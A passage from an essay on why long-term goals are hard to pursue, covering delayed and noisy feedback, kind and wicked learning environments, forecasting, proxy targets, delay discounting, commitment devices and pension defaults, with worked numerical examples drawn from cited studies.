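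| Milan, 2017 | 250 | +9.6 points (p = 0.04) | +€1,517 (p = 0.14) |
| Turin, 2018 | 132 | +15.8 points (p = 0.08) | +€3,254 (p = 0.03) |
| London, 2019 | 261 | +9.7 points (p = 0.04) | +€12,228 (p = 0.16) |
| All four | 759 | +9.8 points (p = 0.001) | +€6,999 (p = 0.03) |

The clearest effect of training founders to test their ideas was that more of them gave those ideas up. Those who quit also did so about 2.7 weeks earlier. Camuffo and colleagues see this as a benefit because it frees founders from projects with little chance of success. Nobody can know what the abandoned projects would have earned, but the trained founders made more money on average even though more of them quit. That would be surprising if the training had mainly led them to drop good ideas.

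A few successful firms could account for much of the difference in revenue, though. Many firms earned nothing, the average was about €15,750, and one firm's revenue grew by almost €1.5 million. The researchers also stopped collecting data after sixteen months at most, and after nine in London, which is early in the life of a company.

The trials also recorded how often founders radically changed what they offered or to whom they offered it. In the first Milan trial, training led to more of these changes. The later trials did not replicate that result, and across all four, training hardly changed the average number. But trained founders were 8.3 percentage points more likely to make exactly one radical change and 3.7 points less likely to make more than two. This would suit a long-term goal, since they neither clung to their first idea nor kept starting again. However, the team has changed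 its reading of the data. Its earlier working paper on the four trials, *A Scientific Approach to Entrepreneurial Decision Making*, reported that trained founders made fewer changes. I would want to see the pattern in a new set of firms before relying on it.

The training changed how founders made decisions, but not by much. Interviewers rated how far each founder used theories and tests on a scale from 0 to 5. The average was 2.2, and training raised it by about 0.3, even with experienced instructors, small classes and founders who had volunteered for a course in management. The outcomes all concerned the founders' businesses, so we don't know whether the founders became more systematic in other parts of their lives, such as planning their pensions.

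## Learning when results come late or not at all

The founder who relabelled his memory cards only had to compare sales to see that he was right. Someone who chooses a career or campaigns for a law may wait years for a result, and even then may not know what caused it. Larrick and Feiler write in *Expertise in Decision Making* that people become experts only through experiences that give them immediate, accurate feedback, which is possible only if the task is predictable. Many long-term goals are unpredictable and don't provide that kind of feedback.

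### Four obstacles

Suppose an activist starts a campaign for a new local law every two years. She can lobby councillors in private or put public pressure on them with petitions. Lobbying succeeds 50% of the time and petitions 30%, but she doesn't know this.

When results come late, she can repeat a mistake several times before she discovers it. If each campaign takes eight years to succeed or fail, she will have started three more before she learns whether the first one succeeded. By then the council will have new members, and she may have forgotten why she chose petitions.

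Noise, the effect of chance on results, can make the worse method look better. Suppose a petition has a 30% chance of working and lobbying has a 50% chance. If someone tries each method once, there is a 15% chance that the petition works and the lobbying doesn't (0.3 × 0.5). There is a 50% chance that both work or both fail, and then they can't tell from the results which is better.

More attempts would average out the noise, but she won't get many. Researchers who compare two methods usually accept a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none, and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The number of attempts they need with each method is roughly:

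n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.7) / (0.5 − 0.3)² ≈ 90

The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to the 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The middle term measures how much the results vary by chance, and the denominator is the squared difference between the methods. The campaigner would need about 180 campaigns, which would take 360 years. In a forty-year career she can run 20, and using each method for ten of them would give her only about a 15% chance of detecting the difference.

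That standard may be too strict for someone who just wants to back the better method. If she ran ten campaigns of each kind and counted the wins, lobbying would be ahead 76% of the time, petitions 12%, and the rest would be ties. So she would probably get the right answer, but only at the end of her career. She would learn sooner if the difference were larger. With success rates of 80% and 20%, about seven attempts with each method would be enough. People with few attempts can therefore learn to avoid a terrible method but will struggle to choose between two decent ones.

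The last obstacle is that a result can have many causes, and more attempts may not show which one mattered. Suppose she lobbies when her allies control the council and uses petitions when they don't. Lobbying would look better even if the two methods were equally good. After 180 campaigns she would be sure that lobbying succeeded more often, but she would wrongly credit the method instead of her allies' control of the council.

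### Kind and wicked environments

In the early twentieth century, a doctor in New York became known for diagnosing typhoid fever very early. He felt patients' tongues and predicted typhoid, and he was always right because his unwashed hands carried the disease from one patient to the next. Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015) retell this story in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* to show how experience can teach the wrong lesson.

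Hogarth and colleagues call a learning environment kind if feedback is plentiful and accurate and connects results to the actions that caused them. In a wicked environment, feedback is poor, misleading or missing. Whether an environment is kind or wicked depends on how well the situation in which people learn matches the one in which they apply what they learned. They illustrate six possibilities with a manager who predicts how well job applicants will perform.

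| Environment | How past experience relates to new cases | The manager's situation |
|---|---|---|
| Kind | They match exactly | Test scores predict performance perfectly |
| Kind | They match apart from random error | Test scores predict performance imperfectly |
| Wicked | Experience leaves some cases out | She never hires low scorers, so she can't see how they would have done |
| Wicked | New cases cover only part of past experience | High scorers have stopped applying, and she hasn't noticed |
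| Wicked | They overlap only in part | The people she hires get special help, which improves their performance |
| Wicked | They have nothing in common | She judges applicants by their looks, which have no bearing on the job |

Hogarth and colleagues proposed the distinction between kind and wicked environments as a way of classifying problems, and they didn't run an experiment to test it. They point out that a kind environment with a lot of random error can be harder to predict than some wicked ones. But more experience can reduce random error, while it might not help when that experience differs systematically from the situation a person needs to predict.

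People's own actions can also make an environment wicked. Someone who gets a bad result from a new method may never try it again, and so never find out that the result was bad luck. Researchers call this the hot stove effect. If the campaigner starts with lobbying and would give it up after one failure, she has a 50% chance of abandoning the better method for good.

Hogarth and colleagues recommend making environments kinder where possible. In earlier experiments, Hogarth and Soyer let people watch a computer simulate a random process many times. Participants then gave quite accurate answers to probability problems that people usually get wrong. A simulation like this could help the campaigner understand how little she can learn from ten campaigns. But she couldn't use it to find out whether lobbying works, because whoever programmed it would already need to know the success rates.

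### When to trust experience

Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein (2009) concluded in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* that people develop skilled intuition only if their environment contains reliable cues to what will happen and they have enough opportunity to learn those cues. Kahneman had spent much of his career showing that intuitive judgement is often wrong, while Klein had studied professionals whose intuitions were remarkably good. They expected to disagree, but they mostly agreed.

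Both conditions hold for fire commanders, who usually think of a single plan, imagine carrying it out, and act on it if it seems to work. They also hold for nurses in newborn intensive care, some of whom could recognise a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive, although they couldn't at first explain how. Researchers' questions about particular cases brought out cues that had not yet appeared in the medical literature.

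A 1992 review by James Shanteau, which Kahneman and Klein discuss, found expertise among livestock judges, test pilots, chess masters and insurance analysts. Experienced stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges and personnel selectors did poorly. Missing feedback explains some of these failures. The textbook chapter *Expertise* notes that recruiters typically don't see how their choices turn out, and judges don't get rapid feedback on their parole decisions. Business decisions are probably somewhere in between. Klein told McKinsey Quarterly that most of them aren't highly predictable, but that they are far more predictable than the situations that worried him and Kahneman, such as picking stocks.

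The same person can be an expert in one part of a job and not in another. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both of Shanteau's lists. The aspiring comedian hears immediately whether a joke works, so after a few hundred nights her sense of what is funny should be good. But she may decide only twice in her life whether to move to another city for her career, so she has little reason to trust her instincts about that.

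But she may feel equally sure of both. Kahneman and Klein warn that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy. As a young man in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt he could predict how each would do. Even after feedback from the training school showed that the assessments were almost worthless, he felt just as convinced about the next candidate.

### Acting before the last action has taken effect

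Delayed results can lead people to overreact. In 1989 the management researcher John Sterman published an analysis of a game in which four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a brewery. Each player orders beer from the next one up the chain, and orders and deliveries take weeks of game time. A case in stock costs 50 cents a week, and a case that a player owes but can't deliver costs a dollar.

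In the beer game, customers buy four cases a week at first, then eight from the fifth week onwards, and nothing else changes. When their stock runs low, players order more, and when the beer doesn't come at once they order more again, so it all arrives weeks later. In the 11 games that Sterman analysed closely, teams ran up average costs of about $2,000, ten times what they would have paid under a simple ordering rule. He estimated that players took into account only about a third of the beer they had already ordered. Afterwards most of them thought customer demand had risen and fallen, when their own orders had caused the swings.

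The players' ignorance of customer demand is only part of the explanation. In a 2006 study, Rachel Croson and Karen Donohue told players in advance how demand would vary, and orders still swung more widely further up the chain. In a 1995 study, Ernst Diehl and Sterman gave individual players a simpler task and found that longer delays led to worse results.

A job-seeker can make the same mistake by sending ten applications, hearing nothing for three weeks, sending forty more, and then having to turn down interviews. These games last only a few hours, so players are unlikely to forget what they ordered. Over ten years, a person could easily lose track of the actions they had already taken, although they would also have more time to think.

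### Forecasts 25 years ahead

People who can't wait for a result may try to predict it. Kahneman and Klein thought large political events were too complex for anyone to forecast in the long term. They relied on a study by Philip Tetlock in which experts did no better than well-informed amateurs, but most of the study's forecasts covered five years or less.

Tetlock had also asked some of the participants for longer forecasts, and by 2022 he could check the 25-year ones. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. In 1988, 13 people estimated how likely each of 21 candidates (almost all of them countries) was to declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, 34 people did the same for a slightly different list, and also estimated the chances of 40 possible border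 changes or secessions.

The researchers scored each forecast by squaring the difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A 90% forecast scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. The table compares the forecasters' scores with those of someone who always predicts no change.

| Topic | Years ahead | Share that changed | Always "no change" | Non-specialists | Specialists |
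|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear status | 5 | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear status | 10 | 10% | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear status | 25 | 12% | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders | 5 | 10% | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders | 10 | 13% | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders | 25 | 23% | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Everyone beat the "no change" rule at 10 and 25 years, so it was too strong to call forecasting that far ahead impossible. Specialists on nuclear weapons also did better than other forecasters. On average, they gave a 72% chance to countries that did go nuclear within 25 years, compared with 52% from non-specialists. They also gave lower chances to countries that didn't, 9% compared with 13%, so their advantage didn't come from rating the risk higher for every country. Specialists on borders had no advantage, and errors about borders grew about 2.5 times as fast as errors about nuclear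 weapons as forecasts looked further ahead.

The evidence is thin, however. The specialists' success with 25-year forecasts depends on three countries: India, Pakistan and North Korea. Only four specialists took part in 1988 and eleven in 1997, and they spent about a minute on each country. Tetlock and colleagues chose subjects that change slowly so that forecasters would have a reasonable chance of success. A follow-up article, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, suggests that the good scores reflect both easy questions and unusually gifted forecasters.

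The forecasters also tended to underestimate how risks add up over time. A 10% risk in each five-year period comes to 41% over 25 years if the periods are independent. Most forecasters who put the risk at 10% or more for the first five years gave figures for later dates that were too low by this calculation. Someone with a 25-year goal could underestimate the risk of illness, divorce or the collapse of their industry in the same way.

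Moreover, these forecasters only had to predict whether something would happen. The campaigner has to know how her own actions would change the chances, which is harder because she never sees what would have happened if she had acted differently.

Often no one can check whether a long-range forecast was right. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* gives vague wording as one reason. A person's resolution to "make a difference in education" over thirty years is also too vague to check. Even a precise forecast can become uncheckable if the organization that collected the relevant data stops doing so.

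### Substitutes for a distant result

The simplest substitute for late or missing results is to monitor progress. In 2016 Benjamin Harkin and colleagues combined 138 experiments, with almost 20,000 participants, in which researchers got some people to monitor their progress towards a goal more often. Those people scored 0.4 standard deviations higher on reaching the goal, so the average person in the monitoring groups did better than about 66% of the others. Monitoring helped more when people wrote their progress down, and when they reported it or made it public.

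Most of these experiments concerned health goals such as losing weight or giving up smoking, where people can see some progress within weeks. The results also depended on what people monitored. Harkin advised people who want to change their diet to monitor what they eat, and those who want to lose weight to monitor their weight. This advice is hard to apply to long-term goals, because people can't yet observe the result they most want to change.

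When results come late or not at all, people can monitor a proxy instead, but a proxy may stop working once it becomes a target. Suppose the founder with her water tests counts how many of her 100 clinics reorder within three months, as a sign that they are finding unsafe water. At first this works well. Forty clinics reorder, 36 of them because they have used up their kits.

She then sets herself a target of 70. She could reach it by making the kit easier to use, which would take a year, or by offering a discount for ordering early, which takes a day. She offers the discount, and 70 clinics reorder. But only 38 have used up their kits, and the rest are stocking up while the price is low. Reorders have risen by 75%, while the number of clinics using the kits has hardly changed. She didn't cheat or forget her goal. She took the quickest way to raise the number, and it was one that didn't help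 anyone find unsafe water. Economists call this Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who described a similar problem in monetary policy in 1975. (Employers who reward what they can measure create the same problem for their staff.)

To notice the drift, she has to check the proxy against something closer to the goal. She could visit ten randomly chosen clinics each quarter and count the unopened boxes. These visits would be too infrequent to guide her from week to week, but they would show her when reorders had stopped being a good proxy.

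She can also split her plan into stages and test the earliest and cheapest ones first:

1. Can nurses read the test correctly? She can find out in an afternoon.
2. Do clinics use it? That takes three months.
3. Do villages treat their water after a bad result? That takes a year.
4. Do fewer children fall ill? That takes several years.

Suppose each stage has a 70% chance of working if the earlier ones have. The whole plan then has a 24% chance of working (0.7^4) and a 51% chance of failing at one of the first two stages. So if the plan is going to fail, she has about a two-in-three chance of finding out within about three months. She learns much less from passing those stages, because the plan would still have about an even chance of failing later.

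Stages can also solve the problem of few repetitions. The founder can't start 180 companies, but she could offer one version of the kit to 90 clinics and another to 90 more, then compare the results after three months. Randomly assigning the versions would also address the problem of many causes. The campaigner has only one council, so she would have to learn from other people's campaigns. Nine careers like hers would produce 180 campaigns, which she could compare if the campaigners recorded their failures too and their councils were similar enough.

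### Vague goals and accountability

Some goals have no early stages that anyone knows how to test. Eli Tyre, who also writes on LessWrong, suspects that this is part of their appeal. He argues that working on "the biggest problems", such as the danger that AI could destroy humanity, is often easier and personally safer than working on smaller ones. People who do it feel important, and their friends admire them. Because they get so little feedback, they never fail completely and visibly, but they also don't learn as much.

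Tyre compares this with trying to build a successful dating app, make $10 million or get 10% more homes built in one's city. Those goals can feel more frightening because failure would be obvious. "Having impact" is too vague for people to hold themselves or anyone else to it. He therefore suggests that many, perhaps most, of the people who seem to be pursuing distant goals are using those goals as cover and affect the future less than they appear to. He thinks effective altruists would probably do better to work mostly on narrow things they might achieve, though he says this is mostly advice to himself.

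One reader gave a supporting example. Someone campaigning for a pause in AI development has to deal with real governments, which may refuse, while someone working to make a future AI system safe can respond to a flaw in their plan by adding it to a list of problems to solve later, which feels like progress.

Other readers objected that this kind of work has more feedback than Tyre allows. Researchers can propose a way to make AI safe, have others try to break it, and look for the general lesson in each failure. People can also learn from philosophical arguments that they are wrong. Euclid couldn't have worked on algebraic topology, a branch of modern mathematics, because he lacked the concepts rather than the feedback. This objection is good where people agree on what counts as a refutation, as mathematicians usually do, but less convincing for predictions about the future of AI. In *Subjective-probability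 forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) asked specialists and skilled general forecasters to debate threats to humanity for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments. The specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI, and neither side changed the other's views much. Still, people may find it easier to agree that a particular proposal fails than to agree on the overall danger.

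Another objection was that the easily measured work may not matter, since people can make measurable progress on something that doesn't affect the outcome. According to this reader, funders of AI safety already favour technical work too heavily, probably because they can judge its success more easily. Someone who gives up a goal for one that is easier to track has also let a proxy replace what they wanted, much as the founder did with her reorders. A participant countered with the mathematician Richard Hamming's view that antigravity isn't an important problem, however valuable it would be, because nobody has a way to attack it. If people can't make real progress on a problem without feedback, it may be a bad one to work on even if it matters a great deal.

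Several readers thought that Tyre had explained why people might choose such work without showing that they were wrong to choose it. People who found companies also want to feel important and are admired by their friends. One researcher agreed that abstract work felt safer to him but denied that this made it bad. They are right that a motive can't show whether the choice is wrong. A better test is to ask what could happen in the next two years that would make this person change the plan. If they can't name anything, they don't meet the condition that results change the plan, however sincere they are.

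Wei Dai's claim about how rare long-term agency is had partly prompted the post, but he drew the opposite lesson to Tyre's. He wants people to do more long-term strategy, but more tentatively, slowly building up traditions, methods and foundations as philosophers have done over the centuries. He asks how civilisation will ever become competent at navigating the future if people do less of it. One advantage of his proposal is that a tradition can outlast a forty-year career. But the people working in it still need some way to find its mistakes, and Dai hopes to avoid the destructive overconfidence of past philosophers.

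One reader proposed that people take a full-time job with good feedback and do their long-term thinking as a hobby. This would limit the damage from bad strategy and might teach them some humility. It wouldn't necessarily make them better strategists, because the skills people learn from quick feedback at work may not carry over to decisions whose results take decades.

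## Preferring rewards that come sooner

Even if the founder with her water tests knew exactly what would work, she would still have to give up a salary this year for orders that may come three years from now. Most people value a reward less if it comes later, which economists and psychologists call delay discounting. This can keep a person from achieving a long-term goal in two ways. She may decide at the start that the distant reward isn't worth the sacrifice, or she may decide that it is and then change her mind when the time comes to make it. All three standard models of discounting allow for the first, but only two allow for the second.

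### Three models

In each model, A is the size of a reward, D is the delay before it arrives, and V is what it is worth to the person now.

- Exponential discounting: V = A × δ^D. The Greek letter δ (delta) stands for the share of its value that a reward keeps for each period of delay. If δ is 0.96 a month, £100 in ten months is worth about £66.
- Hyperbolic discounting: V = A/(1 + kD). A higher k means steeper discounting. If k is 0.1 a month, £100 in ten months is worth £50. The first month of delay takes off 9% of a reward's value, but the thirtieth takes off only 2.5% of what is left.
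- Quasi-hyperbolic discounting: V = A for an immediate reward, and V = β × δ^D × A for a delayed one. The present-bias factor β (beta) is usually below 1. It cuts the value of every delayed reward by the same proportion, whether the delay is a day or ten years. If β is 1, the model is the same as exponential discounting.

Suppose someone can have £60 in 20 months or £100 in 30 months. The table shows what each sum is worth to her now and what it will be worth on the day she can take the £60.

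| Model | £60, seen 20 months ahead | £100, seen 20 months ahead | £60, on the day | £100, on the day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential (δ = 0.96) | £26.50 | £29.40 | £60 | £66.50 |
| Hyperbolic (k = 0.1) | £20 | £25 | £60 | £50 |
| Quasi-hyperbolic (β = 0.7, δ = 0.96) | £18.60 | £20.60 | £60 | £46.50 |

In all three models she first plans to wait for the £100. In the exponential model she keeps to the plan, because each passing month raises the value of both sums by the same proportion, so the £100 is always worth about 11% more to her than the £60. In the hyperbolic model the nearer sum gains value faster, and she changes her mind when the £60 is five months away. In the quasi-hyperbolic model she changes her mind only when she could have the £60 immediately, because until then β reduces the value of both sums by the same proportion.

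An exponential discounter can still be very impatient. If δ were 0.9 a month, she would choose the £60 from the start and never regret it. Even mild discounting matters over long periods. If a reward loses 5% of its value for each year of delay, one that is 30 years away is worth only 21% of its full value. She may never take up a distant goal, but she won't break a plan merely because its date has arrived.

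### Always tomorrow

Present bias can also make someone postpone a task forever. Suppose a woman needs to sort out her pension. Doing so would take 6 units of effort that day and bring benefits worth 8 units later. Her β is 0.7, and she doesn't discount in any other way.

If she plans to do the task tomorrow, β reduces both the cost and the benefit because both lie in the future. The plan is worth 0.7 × (8 − 6) = 1.4 to her, so she decides to do it. When tomorrow comes, the cost is immediate and β reduces only the benefit. Doing the task is now worth 0.7 × 8 − 6 = −0.4, so she puts it off until the next day, when the same thing happens.

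In 1999 the economists Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin used "sophisticated" for people who foresee their own present bias and "naive" for people who don't. If the woman is naive, she believes every evening that she will do the task in the morning, while if she is sophisticated, she knows that she won't. In this case foresight alone doesn't help her, since doing the task today is still worth less to her than never doing it. But it gives her a reason to accept a loss of up to 1.4 today in exchange for an arrangement that forces her to act tomorrow.

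Foresight can be enough to make someone start if the benefit is a little larger. With a benefit of 9, doing the task today is worth 0.3 and planning it for tomorrow is worth 2.1, so a naive person still waits. Someone who realised that waiting meant never doing it would start at once, because 0.3 is better than nothing. O'Donoghue and Rabin also found that foresight can make people more likely to give in to temptation. A dieter who expects to give in next week has less reason to hold out now.

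These examples assume that delaying by a day doesn't reduce the benefit, in which case even a slight bias is enough to keep a naive person waiting. If each day of delay reduced the benefit by c, she would act today once c exceeded 6 × (1 − β)/β, which is about 2.6 units if β is 0.7 but only about 0.4 if β is 0.94. How much present bias gets in the way of long-term goals therefore depends a great deal on β.

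### Measuring impatience

*The globalizability of temporal discounting* (Ruggeri, Panin and colleagues, 2022) used hypothetical choices to test 13,629 people in 61 countries for impatience and several kinds of inconsistent choice, though some surveys of impatience have covered more people. Americans chose between $500 now and $550 in a year. If they took the $500, the researchers raised the later sum to $600 and then to $750. People in other countries chose between comparable shares of a local income. To test for present bias, the researchers delayed both payments by a year. Someone shows present bias if they prefer $500 now to $550 in a year, but prefer $550 in two years to $500 in one.

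On a scale from 0 (always patient) to 19 (always impatient), national averages ranged from 7.1 in Japan to 14.1 in Argentina. Differences between countries never explained more than 20% of the variation, so most of it was between people in the same country. At least one of the anomalies the researchers looked for appeared in 54% of participants. The most common was discounting gains more steeply than losses, which 40% did. Fewer than 40% showed present bias.

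An impatient person can pass the test for present bias, because someone who always takes the earlier sum, whatever the dates, is consistent. That may be why participants in countries with high inflation showed present bias less often, although they were more impatient about gains. The participants were mostly unpaid volunteers recruited online, and the researchers excluded almost half of the original responses, many because people had failed an attention check or answered too fast.

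Money is also awkward to test people with, because they don't have to spend it on the day they get it. Effort is harder to shift between dates. In *Working over Time*, Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2013) had students divide tedious computer tasks, such as transcribing blurred Greek letters, between two dates a week apart. The students chose once a week before the earlier date and again when it arrived, when they gave themselves about 9% less work for that day. The researchers estimated β at about 0.9 for effort and 0.97 for money. In the published version (2015), they concluded that people were slightly inconsistent about money and considerably more so about work.

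Later reviews mostly agree. *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting* (Cheung, Tymula and Wang, 2025) combined 86 studies. After correcting for researchers' tendency to report stronger results, it estimated β at 0.94 for money (95% confidence interval 0.91 to 0.97) and 0.75 for other rewards (0.64 to 0.86). The estimate for effort fell between those for money and for things that people consume. An earlier version of the paper put β for money at 0.87, so the estimated bias has shrunk by about half.

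The gap between money and other rewards is less certain than it appears from these figures. *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation using Convex Time Budgets* (Imai, Rutter and Camerer, 2021) examined 220 estimates from experiments in which people divided a budget between dates. It also found present bias on average, but the difference between types of reward weakened after correcting for selective reporting. If β is about 0.75 for things people enjoy or dislike directly, the woman with the pension would be exactly indifferent between doing the task today and never doing it. Many people would then need only a small push to act.

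### Arithmetic, distrust and optimism

People might take the earlier sum because the later one is hard to value. Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2024), in *Complexity and Time*, tested this by removing the delay. They asked people to value, for instance, $50 that shrinks by 4% twelve times, with the result payable at once. The right answer is about $30.60. People's answers followed the same pattern as when they valued money a year or more away. They undervalued sums that shrank a few times and overvalued sums that shrank many times. From these answers a researcher would calculate a β of 0.85, which would normally indicate present bias, even though no payment was delayed.

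The decline in impatience with longer delays, which the hyperbolic formula describes, was 86% as strong in these problems as in choices with real dates. People who made the mistake in one kind of problem also tended to make it in the other. In another group, the decline was a tenth as strong in decisions that people felt certain about and made consistently. The decline got stronger when the researchers wrote dates or amounts as sums that people had 25 seconds to work out. Enke and his co-authors conclude that errors in valuing rewards cause at least 90% of the decline.

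This is a serious problem for researchers who infer present bias from the shape of a discounting curve. It is much less of a problem for the test that moves both dates back together, because the delay between the two rewards stays the same and is no easier to value. Enke and colleagues also ran that test, and moving both dates back lowered people's implied annual impatience by about 3 to 4 percentage points. The effect was unrelated to how unsure people felt, and it reversed in the problems without a delay. Some present bias about money therefore seems to be real, though small. The objection also barely applies to the results for effort in *Working over Time*, because they come from people who changed their minds about the same two dates.

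Distrust is harder to rule out. If someone thinks there is a 30% chance that any promise of later payment will fall through, however long the delay, she will behave exactly as if her β were 0.7. Moving both dates into the future makes both payments equally doubtful, so she gets the same result as someone with present bias, even on the better test. She may also be right to prefer money now. Ruggeri and colleagues argue that this is rational in a bad financial environment, where the future is less certain.

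Experimenters can reduce distrust by paying for all the work in one sum at the end, as Augenblick and his co-authors did, so that shifting work between dates doesn't affect when the money comes. In many experiments, a random draw decides which of a person's choices will count, and this uncertainty may hide present bias. Reddinger (2025) had workers decide how to divide 30 to 50 minutes of tasks between two weeks, once two days ahead and again just before starting. Present bias was far greater when the choice was certain to count. This is only one experiment, but it suggests that the usual method may underestimate the bias.

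People could also postpone work because they expect to have more time later. In an experiment on effort, Gibson and two co-authors studied how people responded to information about their own past choices. Present bias couldn't explain all of the inconsistency in their choices, but optimism could help explain it. The remedies differ because an optimist needs to see her own record, while someone with present bias may already know it and still put the work off.

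### The marshmallow test

The best-known evidence that patience matters in life comes from studies of young children that the psychologist Walter Mischel began at a Stanford nursery school around 1970. An adult left a child alone with a treat. The child could wait for the adult to return and get a bigger treat, or ring a bell and get the smaller one straight away. Children who waited longer at about age four later scored higher on the SAT, an American university admissions test. As adults, they had a lower body mass index and coped better with difficulties. Mischel came to believe that this kind of willpower influenced people throughout their lives, including how they planned for retirement.

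The original children came from the Stanford community, so their families were unusual. In 2018 Tyler Watts, Greg Duncan and Haonan Quan used a broader American sample of 918 children, concentrating on those whose mothers had not finished college (World Economic Forum, *Why the famous 'Marshmallow test' may be wrong*, 2018). Waiting predicted school achievement at 15 much less well once the researchers allowed for the child's family, home and early abilities. Most of the remaining difference was between children who gave in very quickly and everyone else.

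Sperber, Watts and two co-authors (2024) followed 702 people from the same study to the age of 26. Those who had waited longer had slightly more education, but the correlation was only 0.17, so waiting time accounted for about 3% of the variation. The correlation with body mass index was equally weak. After the researchers adjusted for family background and early abilities, almost none of the links with adult achievement, health or behaviour was statistically significant.

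A study that Mischel worked on followed the original Stanford children into their forties, and it doesn't support the test either. The UCLA Anderson Review's *New study disavows marshmallow test's predictive powers* reports that waiting time failed to predict about a dozen outcomes, including net worth, smoking and how much people procrastinated. Their average net worth was $1.8 million, though, and the effects of patience may be hard to detect among people who are nearly all well off.

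Self-control may still be important, for two reasons. First, the broader sample took a shortened test that ended after seven minutes, and 56% of the children waited the whole time, so researchers couldn't distinguish the fairly patient from the very patient. The adjustments may also have removed some of what researchers wanted to measure, since a child's attention at four probably helps her wait. Second, wider measures of children's behaviour predict adult outcomes better. Sperber and her co-authors cite studies from New Zealand, Britain and the United States in which ratings of attention, hyperactivity and other behaviour predicted children's adult health, wealth and criminal records. Because those ratings cover so much, we can learn little from them about discounting in particular.

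Waiting also depends on whether a child believes the adult, so a child who eats the marshmallow may have correctly judged that the second one isn't coming. *Varieties of trust in preschoolers' learning and practical decisions* describes an experiment in which three- and four-year-olds waited an average of 734 seconds, out of a possible 900, under ordinary conditions. Two groups who had first seen commitments broken waited an average of 535 and 394 seconds.

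### Tying one's own hands

People who expect to change their minds can use a commitment device, which restricts or penalises their own later choices. In 2006 Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin reported a trial with a bank in the Philippines. The bank offered 710 randomly chosen clients an account that locked up their savings until they reached a date or an amount they had chosen. The account paid no extra interest, so clients who trusted themselves to save had little reason to want it.

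Of the 710 clients, 202 (28%) opened the account. Women whose answers to an earlier survey suggested present bias were more likely to do so. After a year, savings in the whole group offered the account, including those who turned it down, had grown by 81 percentage points more than savings in a control group. The clients who opened the account chose their own goal and accepted the lock to keep themselves from withdrawing the money early, so this is an example of long-term agency, at least on a small scale.

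But 72% declined. Some may have had no trouble saving, and others may have wanted access to their money in case someone fell ill. Naive people would also decline, since they see no need to protect themselves. In *Working over Time*, students with more present bias were more likely to accept a binding commitment to their earlier choices. About six in ten students took it when it was free, but hardly any would pay even 25 cents for it. Commitment devices therefore probably miss many of the people who need them most.

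Richard Thaler and Shlomo Benartzi designed a gentler arrangement, Save More Tomorrow, in which employees agree to raise their pension contributions with each pay rise. The increases start in the future, so present bias doesn't discourage employees from agreeing to them, and take-home pay never falls. At the first firm to try it, 78% of those offered the plan joined, though they had been unwilling to save more immediately. The joiners' saving rate rose from 3.5% of pay to 13.6% in 40 months. There was no randomly chosen control group, however, and some joiners might have saved more anyway.

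Employers can go further and make saving the default. They enrol new staff in a pension automatically, and some raise contributions every year unless the employee objects. The same tendency to postpone then works in favour of saving, because opting out takes effort today. Early studies found large increases in the number of people saving. *Smaller than We Thought?* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024) examined how much of the effect remained after several years. It compared 62,430 employees whom nine American firms hired in the year after introducing such a policy with 55,937 they hired in the year before.

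A projection from employees' first year, assuming that 85% accept the automatic increases, gives a rise in saving of 2.6% of income. The actual average rise was 0.6%, or 77% less. Automatic enrolment alone added 0.6% of income, and automatic increases added 0.2% where staff were already enrolled by default. For someone who earns $40,000 a year for 40 years, with returns of 5%, saving an extra 0.6% of income adds about $29,000 by retirement, compared with about $126,000 for an extra 2.6%.

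Choi and colleagues give four reasons for the shortfall:

- Employees who had to sign up for themselves gradually caught up.
- Many people opted out of the increases. In a larger set of 21 firms, only 43% accepted the first one, and by the third this had dropped to 29%.
- Many left before they had worked long enough to keep their employer's contributions.
- When people left a job, they took out 42% of the money in their accounts as cash.

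Nine firms are a small sample, and employees elsewhere have accepted automatic increases more readily. When the researchers assumed a higher acceptance rate of about 60%, the combined effect of both policies rose from 0.8% to 1.1% of income, still far below the early projections.

Present bias would predict these withdrawals, since leaving a job turns a distant pension into money that a person could spend this week. Default policies also raise contributions most among people with the weakest wish to save, who have little motive to leave the money alone. The saver who never opened his pension letters did well partly because he stayed at one firm for thirty years. If he had changed jobs every three years, he would have had to decide about nine times whether to cash in his savings. Choi and his colleagues suggest making savings from earlier jobs harder to withdraw and letting people keep a high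 contribution rate when they change employers.

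## Short-term pressure from jobs, markets, elections and lack of money

People who choose between sooner and later payments in an experiment can usually expect to collect the later one themselves. But someone at work may start a five-year project, change jobs after three years and see her successor get the credit. Even if she is patient, she can have good reason to prefer work that produces results quickly.

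### Credit that ends with the job

Suppose an employee can run project A, which pays 10 after one year, or project B, which pays 30 after five. She gets credit only if she is still in the job when the results arrive, and each year she has a 75% chance of staying. To her, A is worth 7.5 (0.75 × 10) and B about 7.1 (0.75^5 × 30), so she chooses A. Her employer would prefer B, because even if it discounts later results by 10% a year, B is worth 18.6 to it and A only 9.1.

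| Yearly chance of staying | Value of A to her | Value of B to her | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 6.0 | 2.3 | A |
| 75% | 7.5 | 7.1 | A |
| 80% | 8.0 | 9.8 | B |
| 90% | 9.0 | 17.7 | B |

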